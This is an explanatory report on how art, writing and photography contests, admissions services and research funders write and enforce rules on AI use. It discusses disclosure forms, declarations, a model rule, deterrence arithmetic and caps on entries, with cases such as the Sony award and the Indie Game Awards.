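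After the remark had spread around the world, Kudan clarified that she had used AI text only for the replies of AI-built, a fictional chatbot in the novel, and had modified it to suit the story. AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel* quotes her as saying that the passages "barely" filled a page. In a 140-page book, 5% would be seven pages and one page would be about 0.7%. If the prize had capped AI text at 3%, she would have broken the rule by her first estimate but not by her second.

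She also said that when ChatGPT did not answer as she expected, she sometimes put her feelings about that into the main character's lines, an influence that a word count would not detect.

The author kept the prize. Shuichi Yoshida, one of the judges, said that the committee had hardly discussed AI and had thought of it as a character in the novel. That seems reasonable, since readers expect a chatbot's replies to sound like a chatbot. A veteran editor told the news agency Kyodo that publishers would still like to know about AI use in advance, much as they expect authors to cite their sources. A rule that allowed AI text for a fictional AI's speech, provided the author disclosed it, would have dealt with the case without any counting.

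Some organisers limit AI use with a descriptive term instead of a number. Maryland 4-H's *MD 4-H State Equine Art and Photography Contest 2026* (2026), written for entrants aged 8 to 18, strictly prohibits using AI tools to create "significant portions" of an artwork. An eight-year-old entrant and the organiser both have to guess whether a generated sky behind a hand-drawn horse is significant.

The Varsitarian's *2026 F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award adopts AI verification policy* (2026) describes a Philippine prize that requires "predominantly human authorship". The phrase is vague, but the prize asks every entrant for drafts, revision histories, notes or similar material, so its office has some evidence to consider. Joetsu City in Japan has a looser rule for its Ogawa Mimei literary prize, barring only works made solely with generative AI. Read literally, the rule would admit a generated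 story in which the entrant had rewritten one sentence.

### Allowing listed uses

A process-based rule specifies which steps an entrant may and may not take. Entrants know whether they asked a chatbot to rewrite a paragraph, even when they cannot say what share of the final text it produced. An investigator can also look for traces of a particular step in drafts or original camera files, or ask about it in an interview. The table shows how an organiser might rewrite some of the looser rules this way.

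| Loose rule | Process-based version |
|---|---|
| No AI (in a writing contest) | You may use a spelling checker. You may not use AI to write or rephrase any sentence. |
| No AI for significant portions of the artwork | You must draw or paint every visible part of the picture yourself. |
| Colour correction of 10% or less | You may adjust the colour of the whole photograph, but may not recolour individual objects. |
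| May be embellished | You may add effects by hand or with filters to a photograph you took. You may not add anything AI-generated. |

The third version differs from the 10% limit. It permits a strong colour cast over the whole picture, which Colorado's photography category would not. But an organiser can compare the entry with the original file and make a decision the entrant could have predicted.

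"No generated pixels" is a useful short rule for photography contests, but it needs a few exceptions. Phones combine several exposures and process them with AI before the owner sees a picture, and noise reduction recalculates pixels across the frame. An organiser can allow both by name and ban only tools that add, remove or replace things in the scene. Writing contests have a similar problem, because programs that once only marked spelling mistakes can now rewrite whole sentences. Their rules are clearer if they specify the action ("correct" or "rephrase") as well as the type of tool.

 

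A list of allowed uses goes out of date quickly and may not cover a tool that appears between the call for entries and the deadline. The organiser can handle this by inviting questions and publishing every answer, which takes some staff time but spares entrants from guessing.

Using AI for ideas is harder to regulate than using it for wording. The critic Akira Okawada told Kyodo that many authors already use AI to come up with themes or to structure their work. Discussing a plot with AI may leave no trace in the finished story, so a rule against it depends almost wholly on entrants' honesty.

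### Allowing anything that entrants disclose

A disclosure rule avoids most arguments about which uses of AI to allow. It also gives the organiser a rough count of AI entries and lets the public know which works used AI. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* reports that Colorado adopted such a rule the year after Allen's win. Entrants may fear that an honest answer will lower their marks, and the admissions officers' treatment of essays they suspected of AI use gives some reason for that fear.

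Colorado State Fair's *2026 Fine Arts Competition Entry Form* (2026) has one yes/no column for AI use, headed "Created using Artificial Intelligence Generator". An artist who generated the whole picture and one who generated a small patch of background might both circle "Y", or the second might decide the question didn't apply.

Disputes can arise even when an entrant discloses using AI, as happened at the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards. The German photographer Boris Eldagsen used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 to make *Pseudomnesia: The Electrician*, which looks like a 1940s portrait of two women, and entered it in the Creative category of the Open competition.

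Eldagsen's account appears in Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* (2023). The organisers told him in mid-February that they had selected his image, and he immediately explained how he had made it. He said they could either disqualify him or award him the prize and hold a public discussion of such work. They replied that he could keep the award but, he says, ignored his suggestion of a discussion.

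The organisers announced the win on 14 March. Eldagsen wrote on his blog that working with AI generators was "a co-creation, in which I am the director" (quoted in PetaPixel's *Artist Refuses Prize After His AI Image Wins at Top Photo Contest*, 2023). At the London ceremony in April, he walked on stage uninvited and refused the prize, saying that AI images and photographs should not compete with each other.

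The organisers agreed that Eldagsen had told them about the AI before the announcement. A spokesperson quoted in *The camera never lies?* (Seymour, 2023) said that he had confirmed the "co-creation" of the image using AI, and that the judges had known it was AI-generated when they awarded the prize. The spokesperson also accused him of "deliberate attempts at misleading us" and said that this invalidated the warranties he had given about his entry. DW's *Photography award winner admits image was AI-generated* (2023) reports that the organisers removed the accusation from their statement later the same day. They maintained that they had wanted a discussion with Eldagsen, who called this claim "nonsense".

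It is unclear whether the judges knew about the AI when they first picked the image. If Eldagsen disclosed it only after hearing he had been selected, they could have chosen the image knowingly only by confirming their choice afterwards. "Co-creation" was also too vague for a disclosure, because it could describe a photograph with some AI retouching or an image that began with a prompt.

The category's wording gave the organisers no clear reason to refuse an AI image. They described the category as welcoming "various experimental approaches to image making", from cyanotypes, an early type of print, to "cutting-edge digital practices". An AI image fits that description easily, though it fits the name of the awards much less well. A sentence saying whether entries had to begin with a camera would have settled the matter before anyone entered.

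A disclosure also has to reach the right people. In a Chinese science fiction contest in 2023, the journalism professor Shen Yang won a second prize with a story he had generated in about three hours using 66 prompts. AI Business reports that Fu Changyi, an official of the association running the contest, knew the story was AI-generated but kept this from the judges as "an experiment". Three of the six judges voted for it. Not telling them probably gave the story a fairer reading, but the organiser should set that policy beforehand and tell all the entrants.

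Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award, a prize for fiction with a scientific imagination, has openly accepted AI work for years. According to AI Business, around the time of the Akutagawa dispute the award banned entrants from using AI text verbatim and required them to keep records of their process. In its rules for the 13th round in 2025, Nikkei, the newspaper company that runs the award, accepts entries from non-humans, including AI, as long as a guardian or agent can be contacted. It also limits each person to one entry.

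Such a contest can change quickly. In that round, the number of works that Nikkei recognised as partly AI-created rose from 93 to 491, while total entries rose from 1,657 to 2,107 (Nikkei, *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏*, 2026).

| | 12th round | 13th round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly AI-created works | 93 | 491 | +398 |
| All other works | 1,564 | 1,616 | +52 |
| AI share of entries | 5.6% | 23.3% | +17.7 points |

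AI works therefore account for nearly nine-tenths of the growth. They also took three of the four awards in the general division, including the Grand Prix. If they had won in proportion to their share of all entries, they would have taken about one. Four awards are too few to prove much, and AI works may have made up a larger share of entries in the general division than in the junior one. Some of the "other" works may have involved undisclosed AI use. This could be a good outcome for a prize that wants inventive stories, but a prize that wants to discover new writers has more reason to be careful about adopting the same rule.

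### Giving AI work its own category

Eldagsen wanted organisers to create separate competitions for AI images. Separate competitions let judges compare AI entries with one another and give people who enjoy working with AI somewhere legitimate to enter. Japan's AI Noberisuto Literary Prize, which dates from 2022, goes further and accepts only short pieces and poems written with the help of one named AI tool (*When AI Magic Meets Creative Writing*, 2026).

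Separate categories still depend on entrants choosing the right one. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, an international photography competition. The picture, *F L A M I N G O N E*, shows a flamingo that appears headless because its neck is tucked out of sight as it scratches its belly. Astray told CBS News that he had seen people enter AI images in photography contests and wanted to turn the story around. Astray (2024) writes that he hoped to show that nature and its human interpreters could still beat the machine.

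Artnet News reports that the judges came from institutions including *The New York Times*, Getty Images, the Centre Pompidou and Christie's. They gave the photograph third place in the AI category, and it also won the public vote. The organisers disqualified it after Astray revealed that it was a real photograph.

Even careful judges would have had little reason to suspect that Astray's strange picture was a photograph, because every picture in the category was supposed to be AI-generated. Astray's success shows that an AI category needs its own entry condition and its own evidence, such as the prompts and intermediate images. Otherwise a photographer can take a prize from people who followed the rules.

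If the main category carries more money or prestige, the more likely abuse is entering a convincing AI image there. An AI category gives honest AI users an alternative but doesn't help identify dishonest ones. Allen, Eldagsen, Kudan and Astray all spoke publicly about how they had made their work, but an entrant who only wanted to keep the prize would have said nothing.

A small contest may also struggle to fill a second category or find judges for it. Colorado avoided adding a category by putting AI work in the existing digital arts category and keeping it out of photography. Digital painters may not like this, since their work now competes directly with AI-generated images.

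### A model rule

The following rule is for a short story prize that wants to reward writers' own skill. It combines a list of permitted uses with a limited duty to disclose.

> 1. You must have written your story yourself. You may not use AI to write, rephrase or translate any part of it, except as clause 3 allows.

This clause lists actions, so it applies equally to a chatbot and to a rewriting button in a word processor. Organizers who welcome people writing in a second language might want to allow translation. A photography contest could use this rule instead: "Your entry must begin with a photograph you took. You may not add, remove or replace anything in the scene, with or without AI."

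> 2. You may use software to correct spelling, punctuation and grammar. You may also use AI for research and to discuss ideas.

Contest organisers could rarely prove that an entrant had discussed ideas with a chatbot, so banning such discussions would mostly disadvantage honest entrants. An organiser who cares mainly about original ideas could still ban them, knowing that the ban relies on trust. A comparable rule for photography would allow cropping, noise reduction and changes to the brightness or colour of the whole image.

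> 3. You may include AI-generated text that your story presents as the words of an AI, such as a chatbot's replies. You must identify these passages on the entry form.

Kudan's novel would have met this condition. The exception depends on the text's role in the story, so nobody has to calculate a percentage.

> 4. If you are unsure whether you may use a tool, ask us at least 14 days before the deadline. We will publish the answer for all entrants.

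New tools will appear after the organiser has written the list of allowed uses, and entrants will ask about them. Publishing the answers prevents one entrant from receiving private permission that the others don't know about.

> 5. On the entry form, name any AI tool you used and say what you used it for. Judges will not see your answer.

Asking entrants to describe how they used AI is more useful than giving them a yes/no box, and it would have prompted Allen to explain "via Midjourney". Keeping the answer from the judges protects entrants who used AI in permitted ways from losing marks for admitting it.

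> 6. Keep your drafts and notes until we announce the winners. We may ask finalists to show them to us and discuss how they wrote the story.

Entrants need to know before they start that they may be asked for early drafts, because they can't recreate them afterwards. Asking only finalists keeps the work manageable for a small office.

> 7. If we believe you have broken these rules, we will show you the evidence and consider your reply before we decide. We may then disqualify the entry and withdraw any prize.

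The Sony organisers had no agreed next step when Eldagsen told them how he had made his image. This clause gives the office a procedure and a penalty that entrants agree to when they enter, and it bars disqualification on suspicion alone.

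## Asking entrants to declare their use of AI

Many organisers ask entrants to sign a declaration (also called an attestation) stating whether and how they used AI. Declarations cost almost nothing to collect, even from thousands of people. The Caine Prize announced its first AI declarations on the day it closed the review of its 2026 winner.

### What a signature changes

A clear, signed declaration makes it hard for an entrant to claim ignorance of the rule, and it gives the organiser simpler grounds for taking back an award. At the Colorado State Fair, anyone who wanted to disqualify Jason Allen would have had to argue about the meaning of "original artwork". If he had signed a statement that he had not used an image generator, the fair would only have had to show that the statement was false.

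A declaration probably deters some people too, especially those who would stretch a vague rule but would not sign a false statement. Nobody knows how many, because contests rarely run both with and without a declaration in the same year. Many applicants to the master's programme described earlier apparently broke a ban they had signed, though more might have broken it if they had not had to sign.

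Collecting declarations does not help an organiser find the false ones. If all 1,000 entrants sign and 200 of them are lying, the organiser has 1,000 identical forms. Evidence against an entry has to come from somewhere else, such as drafts, an interview, a tip from the public or the entrant's own admission.

### How a game lost two awards

At the Indie Game Awards in December 2025, the evidence of AI use was an admission. The organiser, Six One Indie, had a rule that "games developed using generative AI are strictly ineligible for nomination", as quoted by The A.V. Club. The French studio Sandfall Interactive entered its role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, and the studio's representatives agreed that they had used no generative AI in development, according to the awards' statement in GamesBeat.

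Players had already found signs that this was wrong. Within days of the game's release in April, some spotted textures that looked AI-generated, including a pillar covered in posters with garbled text. Sandfall replaced the images within five days and called one a "placeholder texture" in its patch notes. PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur* reports that the studio's co-founder François Meurisse then told the Spanish newspaper El País that the team had used "some AI, but not much". El País later updated the article to say that nothing in the game was made with generative AI.

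The awards premiered on 18 December, and *Clair Obscur* won Game of the Year and Debut Game. The same day, Sandfall confirmed that it had used generative AI. Within three days, the nomination committee withdrew both prizes and gave them to the next-highest-ranked games, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*, as Video Games Chronicle's *Clair Obscur* (2025) reports.

The declaration let the committee decide quickly. The committee had a rule about development, a statement from the studio and an admission that contradicted the statement, so it did not have to judge how much a few posters mattered in a very large game or whether removing them had fixed the problem.

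The declaration had not kept the game out, and nobody seems to have compared it with what players and journalists had published months earlier. A web search on each finalist would have given the committee reason to ask about it. The committee could also have asked finalists to confirm their declarations a few weeks before the premiere, when the game would have lost a nomination rather than two public awards.

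It is not clear why Sandfall signed. The person who filled in the form may have been thinking of the current version of the game, which no longer contained the AI images, while the rule covered all of the studio's work during development. In a team, the person signing may also not know what a colleague used to make a temporary poster. A form for team projects should therefore ask explicitly about placeholders and discarded material, and ask the person signing to check with everyone who worked on the entry.

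### Current wordings compared

| Contest | Who declares, and when | AI help still allowed | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caine Prize 2027 | The publisher for every story; the writer if shortlisted | Spelling and grammar tools | Story not accepted |
| Nebula Awards | The author, on accepting a nomination | None from large language models | Disqualification |
| Common App (US colleges) | Every applicant, on submission | Varies by college | Loss of place, expulsion, loss of degree |
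| UCAS (UK universities) | Every applicant, on submission | Ideas, structure, checking readability | Possible loss of offers |

The Caine Prize's *HOW TO ENTER* rules for 2026 did not mention AI. For 2027, the prize accepts neither AI-generated works nor stories translated using AI, according to Opportunities For Africans' *The Caine Prize Award 2027 for African Writing (£10,000 Cash Prize)* (2026). Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) adds that AI-generated text is ineligible even if the writer has edited or rewritten it. Without that rule, an entrant could generate a draft, change a word in each sentence and feel fairly justified in declaring that the story was not AI-generated.

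Publishers submit the stories for this prize, so they make the AI declaration for each entry. Writers make one only if they reach the shortlist. Publishers may know little about whether a writer used AI, because the 2027 prize is open to stories published as far back as October 2023 and a small magazine may never have asked its contributors. The 2026 rules already required publishers to get the author's consent before submitting a story, so they could easily have the author sign the declaration at the same time.

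The policy also requires the writer's consent before anyone at the prize runs a story through a detector. Farook (2026), the director-general of the Commonwealth Foundation, said her organisation did not use AI checkers on its short story entries, which are unpublished, because of a similar concern about consent. The Caine Prize only takes published stories, however, so its rule can't stop people outside the prize from running them through a detector, as The Atlantic did with the 2026 winner. Organisers who want to adopt the rule should ask for consent on the entry form and explain what will happen if the writer refuses, because asking only after an accusation puts the writer in a difficult position.

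The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) originally excluded works "wholly written" with large language models from its annual Nebula Awards. Authors who had used a model at any point had to disclose this when they accepted a nomination, and voters would see how they had used it. Authors and fans condemned this as a half-measure, and SFWA changed the rules within hours, Gizmodo reports. The new rules exclude works written "either wholly or partially" by these tools, and disqualify any work whose author discloses using one "at any point during the writing process" (both versions are in Ristau, *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards (NEW!)*). SFWA apologized three days later, according to a note on its *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (2025).

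One of the two new sentences covers who wrote the text. The other seems to cover even an author who asked a chatbot how long a horse can gallop, and a careful author could be unsure whether to disclose that. Under the old version, an author who disclosed using AI might have lost some votes, but under the new one she will lose the nomination. She can still avoid disclosing it by declining the nomination without giving a reason.

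Students use the Common App, an online form, to apply to many US colleges at once. Each applicant certifies that everything submitted is "my own work, factually true, and honestly presented", and Common App sends the signature and date to the college. That statement does not mention AI, but a separate fraud policy, quoted in Brown University's *Integrity in the Application Process*, bars applicants from intentionally misrepresenting as their own "the substantive content or output of an artificial intelligence platform". An applicant who used AI could still argue that the misrepresentation was not intentional or that the AI's contribution was not substantive.

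Colleges fill the gap with different rules. Brown permits AI only for checking spelling and grammar. The University of Notre Dame also allows brainstorming before the applicant starts to write. A student who discussed essay topics with a chatbot and applied to both would have followed Notre Dame's rule but probably broken Brown's, even though the student signed the same statement for both applications.

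UCAS, Britain's central admissions service, has applicants declare that nobody else, and no AI software, provided their personal statement. Its *A guide to using AI and ChatGPT with your personal statement* warns that submitting a largely generated statement could count as cheating. But the guide recommends ChatGPT for rephrasing sentences and says Microsoft Copilot "can create a first draft of a paragraph" from an applicant's bullet points, though it tells applicants not to paste in AI text as their final version. An applicant who reworks a paragraph drafted by Copilot has followed the guide, but may not be able to sign the declaration truthfully. The Caine Prize's policy on rewritten text would not allow that paragraph.

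UCAS screens every undergraduate statement, according to its *SIMILARITY GUIDANCE FOR APPLICANTS*, using software that detects copying by looking for passages that match other statements. But a chatbot can write a new statement for each applicant, and most of those would presumably pass.

### Wording the form

These examples suggest describing actions on the form itself, so that entrants don't have to look up a separate policy to find out what they are signing. The ACU (Association of Commonwealth Universities) has a template for applications that separates an overall declaration from the details of AI use and ends with a final declaration. A short story prize with the model rule above could manage with one paragraph and a box for details:

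> I wrote this story myself. Except in the passages I list below, I did not use AI to write, rephrase or translate any of it, including early drafts that I later rewrote. If you choose me as a finalist, I will show you my drafts and discuss them with you. I understand that you may withdraw a prize if any of this is untrue.

The promise to show drafts matters most, because it lets the organiser check the rest of the declaration. The organiser can add a separate tick-box for consent to a detector scan, so a writer can refuse the scan and still enter.

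### When honesty pays

Whether a declaration deters an entrant who cares only about money depends on the chance of being caught and the penalty. Suppose a prize is worth £2,500, and an entrant has a 0.1% chance of winning without AI and a 0.3% chance with it. The organiser checks only the winner and catches a cheat with probability q. A cheat who is caught loses the prize and suffers a further loss F, measured in pounds, such as a ban from future contests or public embarrassment.

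An honest entry is worth, on average,

0.001 × £2,500 = £2.50

A dishonest entry is worth

0.003 × [(1 − q) × £2,500 − q × F]

Honesty pays if the first figure is larger. Dividing both by 0.003 gives

£833 > (1 − q) × £2,500 − q × F

and therefore

F > [(1 − q) × £2,500 − £833] ÷ q

With a 50% chance of being caught, the bracket is £1,250 − £833 = £417, and dividing by 0.5 gives about £833. With a 10% chance, it is £2,250 − £833 = £1,417, and dividing by 0.1 gives about £14,170.

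| Chance that a winning cheat is caught | Further loss needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 67% or more | None; losing the prize is enough |
| 50% | £833 |
| 25% | £4,170 |
| 10% | £14,170 |
| 5% | £30,830 |

No short story prize can impose a £14,170 penalty, though public disgrace might cost an established writer that much. An organiser has far more control over the chance of detection. Raising it from 10% to 50%, perhaps by interviewing the winner and examining their drafts, cuts the necessary penalty by 94%.

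Universities can expel a student or revoke a degree, which is a much larger loss than losing any prize. Brown also checks a random sample of admitted students who plan to enrol, but it only asks school counsellors to confirm a few facts, which is unlikely to reveal who wrote an essay. If the chance of detection is close to zero, even the threat of expulsion may not outweigh the advantage of cheating.

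The model leaves out several things, and the most important may be the time AI saves. If an entrant values the work AI saves her at £20, that alone is more than the £7.50 a dishonest entry could be worth with no checks. Even with a 50% chance of detection, F would then have to exceed about £14,170. Penalties that fall only on winners do little to deter someone who mainly wants to save an evening, because she almost certainly won't win. But many people enter writing contests because they like writing, and they don't mind spending the time.

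The calculation also assumes that checks never go wrong. If the organiser takes the prize from an honest winner 10% of the time, and that winner suffers the same loss F, the penalty needed at a 50% detection rate rises from £833 to about £1,070. A heavier penalty also does more harm to each person falsely accused. Winning is often worth more than the prize money, since it can bring an agent or a book deal, and that raises every figure in the table. AI can triple an entrant's odds only while most rivals don't use it. The model also leaves out conscience, which is probably why most honest people are honest and is the part of their thinking that a signature is most likely to influence.

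### What honest entrants lose by disclosing

Entrants who use AI in permitted ways may lose marks for declaring it. The admissions officers marked essays down when they only suspected AI use, and a signed declaration could plausibly have a stronger effect.

The earlier experiments with AI labels on paintings and short stories gave mixed results. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people who use AI at work, such as teachers and designers. Participants had less trust in people who disclosed their AI use than in those who said nothing, and they had the least trust in people whose AI use someone else exposed. Entrants who used AI are therefore better off disclosing it only if they expect to be found out, so a contest that rarely checks gives them a reason to stay silent.

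Even a small penalty for disclosing AI use matters when few entries get through. At the Commonwealth prize, only about 2.6% of stories get past the first readers. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that disclosure lowers a story's score by a fifth of a standard deviation, a bias few readers would notice in themselves. An otherwise typical entrant's chance of reaching the longlist then falls to about 1.6%, a drop of more than a third. A dyslexic writer who admits to using an AI spelling checker could face that drop even though the rules allow the tool.

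Hiding the answers from judges, as the model rule does, avoids most of this. It also helps not to ask about trivial uses such as spelling checkers, because entrants who have to declare those learn to leave things out. Some contests do need judges to consider AI use. An arts award described by UAEU (United Arab Emirates University) allows AI as a "supportive means", requires entrants to disclose it at every stage, and lets the judges decide whether it has replaced the artist's own creativity. These judges could score the work before reading the disclosures, so that any change they then make to a mark is visible and needs a reason.

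An organiser could also let entrants correct a declaration, or withdraw, without penalty until the shortlist comes out. Some people sign in a hurry or misread the question, and fixing the mistake early is easier for everyone than revoking an award.

### "Human authored" certificates

Some writers now make a declaration of their own. The Authors Guild, a professional association for writers in the United States, launched its "Human Authored" certification in January 2025. The certification relies on the author's attestation that a person wrote the book's text, and it allows minor uses of AI such as spelling and grammar checks. The author then signs a licence to use the Guild's trademarked logo, and the Guild lists the book in a public database.

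The licence gives the Guild grounds to act if it discovers that an author has put the logo on an AI-generated book, because the author has broken an agreement and misused a trademark. Readers can use the database to confirm that the logo is genuine, but not that the author's statement is true.

A certificate's usefulness to a contest depends on how many dishonest entrants are willing to get one. Take 1,000 entries again, 200 of them AI-generated, and suppose that 95% of the honest entrants and 80% of the dishonest ones have a certificate. The certified entries would then include 760 human works and 160 AI-generated ones, so about 83% would be human, compared with 80% of all entries. If only 10% of the dishonest entrants had a certificate, the figure would be about 97%. Nobody has published the real proportions, but an entrant who has already signed a false entry form has little reason not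 to sign a second false statement.

Certificates also suit books better than most contest entries, which are often short and unpublished. An organiser who required one would add a step for honest writers and learn very little about dishonest ones. A writer who has kept dated drafts can offer much better evidence.

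## Limiting the number of entries

An organiser can use drafts and declarations to examine a few finalists, but somebody first has to read all the entries. AI makes entries easier to produce, so people send more of them. This can hurt honest entrants even if no AI-generated entry wins.

### What extra entries cost

Suppose a funder has 200 grants to give and receives 1,000 applications. Four reviewers each spend three hours on every application. Then AI makes applications quicker to write, and 2,000 arrive.

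| | 1,000 applications | 2,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 20% | 10% |
| Review hours, with four reviewers each | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Review hours per grant awarded | 60 | 120 |
| Reviewers per application, if the hours stay at 12,000 | 4 | 2 |

Everyone's odds halve if the new applications are as good as the old ones. If the new ones are all hopeless and the reviewers reject them, the original applicants still share 200 grants and keep their 20% odds, but the funder has spent 12,000 extra hours reviewing the rejected applications.

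Few funders can find that many hours, so each application will probably get less attention. This matters because reviewers agree so little. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on 4,000 social science proposals in which reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.2. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average score:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

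Here k is the number of reviewers, r is the correlation between any two reviewers' scores, and R, the reliability, is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects what reviewers agree on rather than individual taste or luck. If r is 0.2, R is 0.50 with four reviewers and 0.33 with two. With two reviewers, strong applicants therefore lose more often to weaker ones, who may be just as honest.

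Applicants are likely to respond to lower success rates by applying more often, which makes things worse. At a 20% success rate, a researcher needs five applications on average to win a grant, and at 10% she needs ten. Many reviewers are also applicants, so they have more to write as well as more to read. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, finds that the loss can grow further if reviewers withdraw.

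### How much numbers have grown

In the best-known early case, the science fiction monthly *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in February 2023 after its editor, Neil Clarke, counted about 500 machine-written stories in less than three weeks, alongside roughly 700 genuine ones. He wasn't tempted to publish any of the machine-written stories, but they gave his staff about 70% more submissions to deal with. The magazine reopened the next month, and its guidelines bar stories written, developed or assisted by AI tools.

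Research funders and conferences now face increases of a similar size. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds projects that researchers propose themselves, received 60% more applications for its 2027 Starting Grants than in the previous round, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about twice as many papers as usual. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* also gives figures for ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) gives monthly figures for arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review.

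| | Earlier | Latest | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC Starting Grants | 4,807 (2026 call) | 7,710 (2027 call) | 60% |
| arXiv, one month | 20,569 (September 2024) | 40,363 (September 2026) | 96% |
| STOC | About 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) | About 108% |
| ICLR | 20,000 (2026) | 60,000 (2027) | 200% |

Wider eligibility, as well as AI, has increased applications to the ERC. The ERC widened the window for Starting Grants from 2–7 years after a PhD to 0–10 years, which let in many new applicants. But the wider window can't explain the 37% rise in applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, that The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports between 2024 and 2026.

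The projected success rate for Starting Grants fell from 8.8% to 4.8%, mostly because there were more applications and partly because there were fewer grants. The earlier rate implies about 423 grants, compared with up to 373 this time. With 423 grants again, the rate would have been about 5.5%.

Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), had this problem before ChatGPT. Its applications have nearly doubled since 2017 while its award rate has fallen from 36% to 19%, according to *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026). Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, attributes the high volumes partly to AI and partly to tight funding, which leaves researchers competing for fewer opportunities.

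The book market shows how weak competitors can still hurt honest writers. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 12% of sales. The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold from early 2023 to early 2026, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Both multiples are large partly because the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it began with very few. A better comparison, using only each book's first 90 days, found that revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres, even among books with no AI text. The study can't prove that AI caused the fall, though revenue for human-written books fell most where AI books were most common.

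AI can close a contest without overwhelming it with entries. The Australian STEM Videogame Challenge, which is ending after 12 years, asked school students to submit a game with a design document and a short trailer. Although press reports described the contest as overrun, Cathy Zemaitis of the organiser, ACER, says in *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop* (Parrish, 2026) that AI was "making it harder to judge what students made themselves". A limit on entries wouldn't have solved that problem, and most students presumably entered only one game anyway. ACER would have needed some way to watch the students work or ask them about their games.

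### AI in grant proposals

In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated AI use in grant proposals. They obtained every proposal, funded or not, that two large American universities sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) between 2021 and 2025. They estimated the share of sentences AI had modified by comparing the words in each abstract with those in older abstracts and in AI rewrites of the same texts. The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Proposals fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and one with around 10–15%.

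When the same researcher used more AI, her NIH proposals were more likely to succeed. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding. NSF proposals showed no clear difference. These are correlations, and a researcher may use more AI on the proposals she takes most seriously.

Proposals with more AI text also resembled recently funded work more closely. To check whether style alone explained this, Qian and colleagues had AI rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewrites scored almost the same for distinctiveness as the originals, which suggests that the ideas had become more conventional. Reviewers may therefore have more proposals to read and fewer differences between them.

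In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted how often 221,425 funded abstracts used words and phrases that AI overuses. After ChatGPT's release, the frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 54% at UKRI and 27% at NIH. It has since fallen at NSF and UKRI but kept climbing at NIH. The fall might mean that researchers use AI less, that newer models use fewer of those words, or that applicants have learned to remove them.

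NIH has the strictest rule of the three. Under a policy notice (NIH, 2025), it will not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" the whole application or any section of it. It allows AI help for "limited aspects or in specific circumstances". If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation, refuse costs, withhold future awards or end the grant. NSF holds researchers responsible for accuracy and originality and encourages them to disclose AI use.

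The word "substantially" is as vague as the limits on AI in art contests. A researcher who thinks of an experiment and has AI draft the methods section can't tell whether she has broken the rule, and the penalties are serious. Universities have had to create their own procedures for dealing with the rule. The University of California, San Francisco, for example, requires lead researchers to certify their applications before the university sends them to NIH, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The continued rise in AI-associated words at NIH doesn't show that the rule has failed, because many of the projects in the data were funded from applications written before the rule took effect in September 2025.

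### Caps on entries per person

The same NIH notice limits each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year. NIH had found that AI allowed some researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The limit includes renewals and resubmissions, and an application with several lead researchers counts towards each one's limit.

A cap is easy to run and understand. How much it reduces the total depends on how many entries each person sends. Suppose that, in the earlier funder example, 10 people send 40 applications each and 1,600 others send one each. A limit of six cuts the total from 2,000 to 1,660 and raises the average success rate from 10% to 12%. But if 2,000 people send one application each, the cap doesn't reduce the total.

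The second pattern may be closer to reality. NIH says that relatively few researchers submit more than six applications a year. ICLR now allows 20 papers per author, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award allowed only one entry per person in 2025, but its entries still rose by 27%.

arXiv's cap has had a similar start. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit two new papers a month and have no more than three under consideration at once. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,152 submissions that month, a new record and 4% more than in September. The total might have risen faster without the cap, and one month is too short a trial to tell.

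Total submissions may also be the wrong measure. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up far more than their share of the volunteer moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks. If the cap stops those authors, the moderators' workload could fall even if submissions rise. September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 for every 100 papers, and a fall in that figure would be a better sign of success than a fall in submissions.

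The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, so telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five colleagues could submit ten papers a month between them, while someone who works alone is limited to two. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which discourages people from submitting weak work but means that a paper rejected by a moderator's mistake uses up one of the submitter's two chances.

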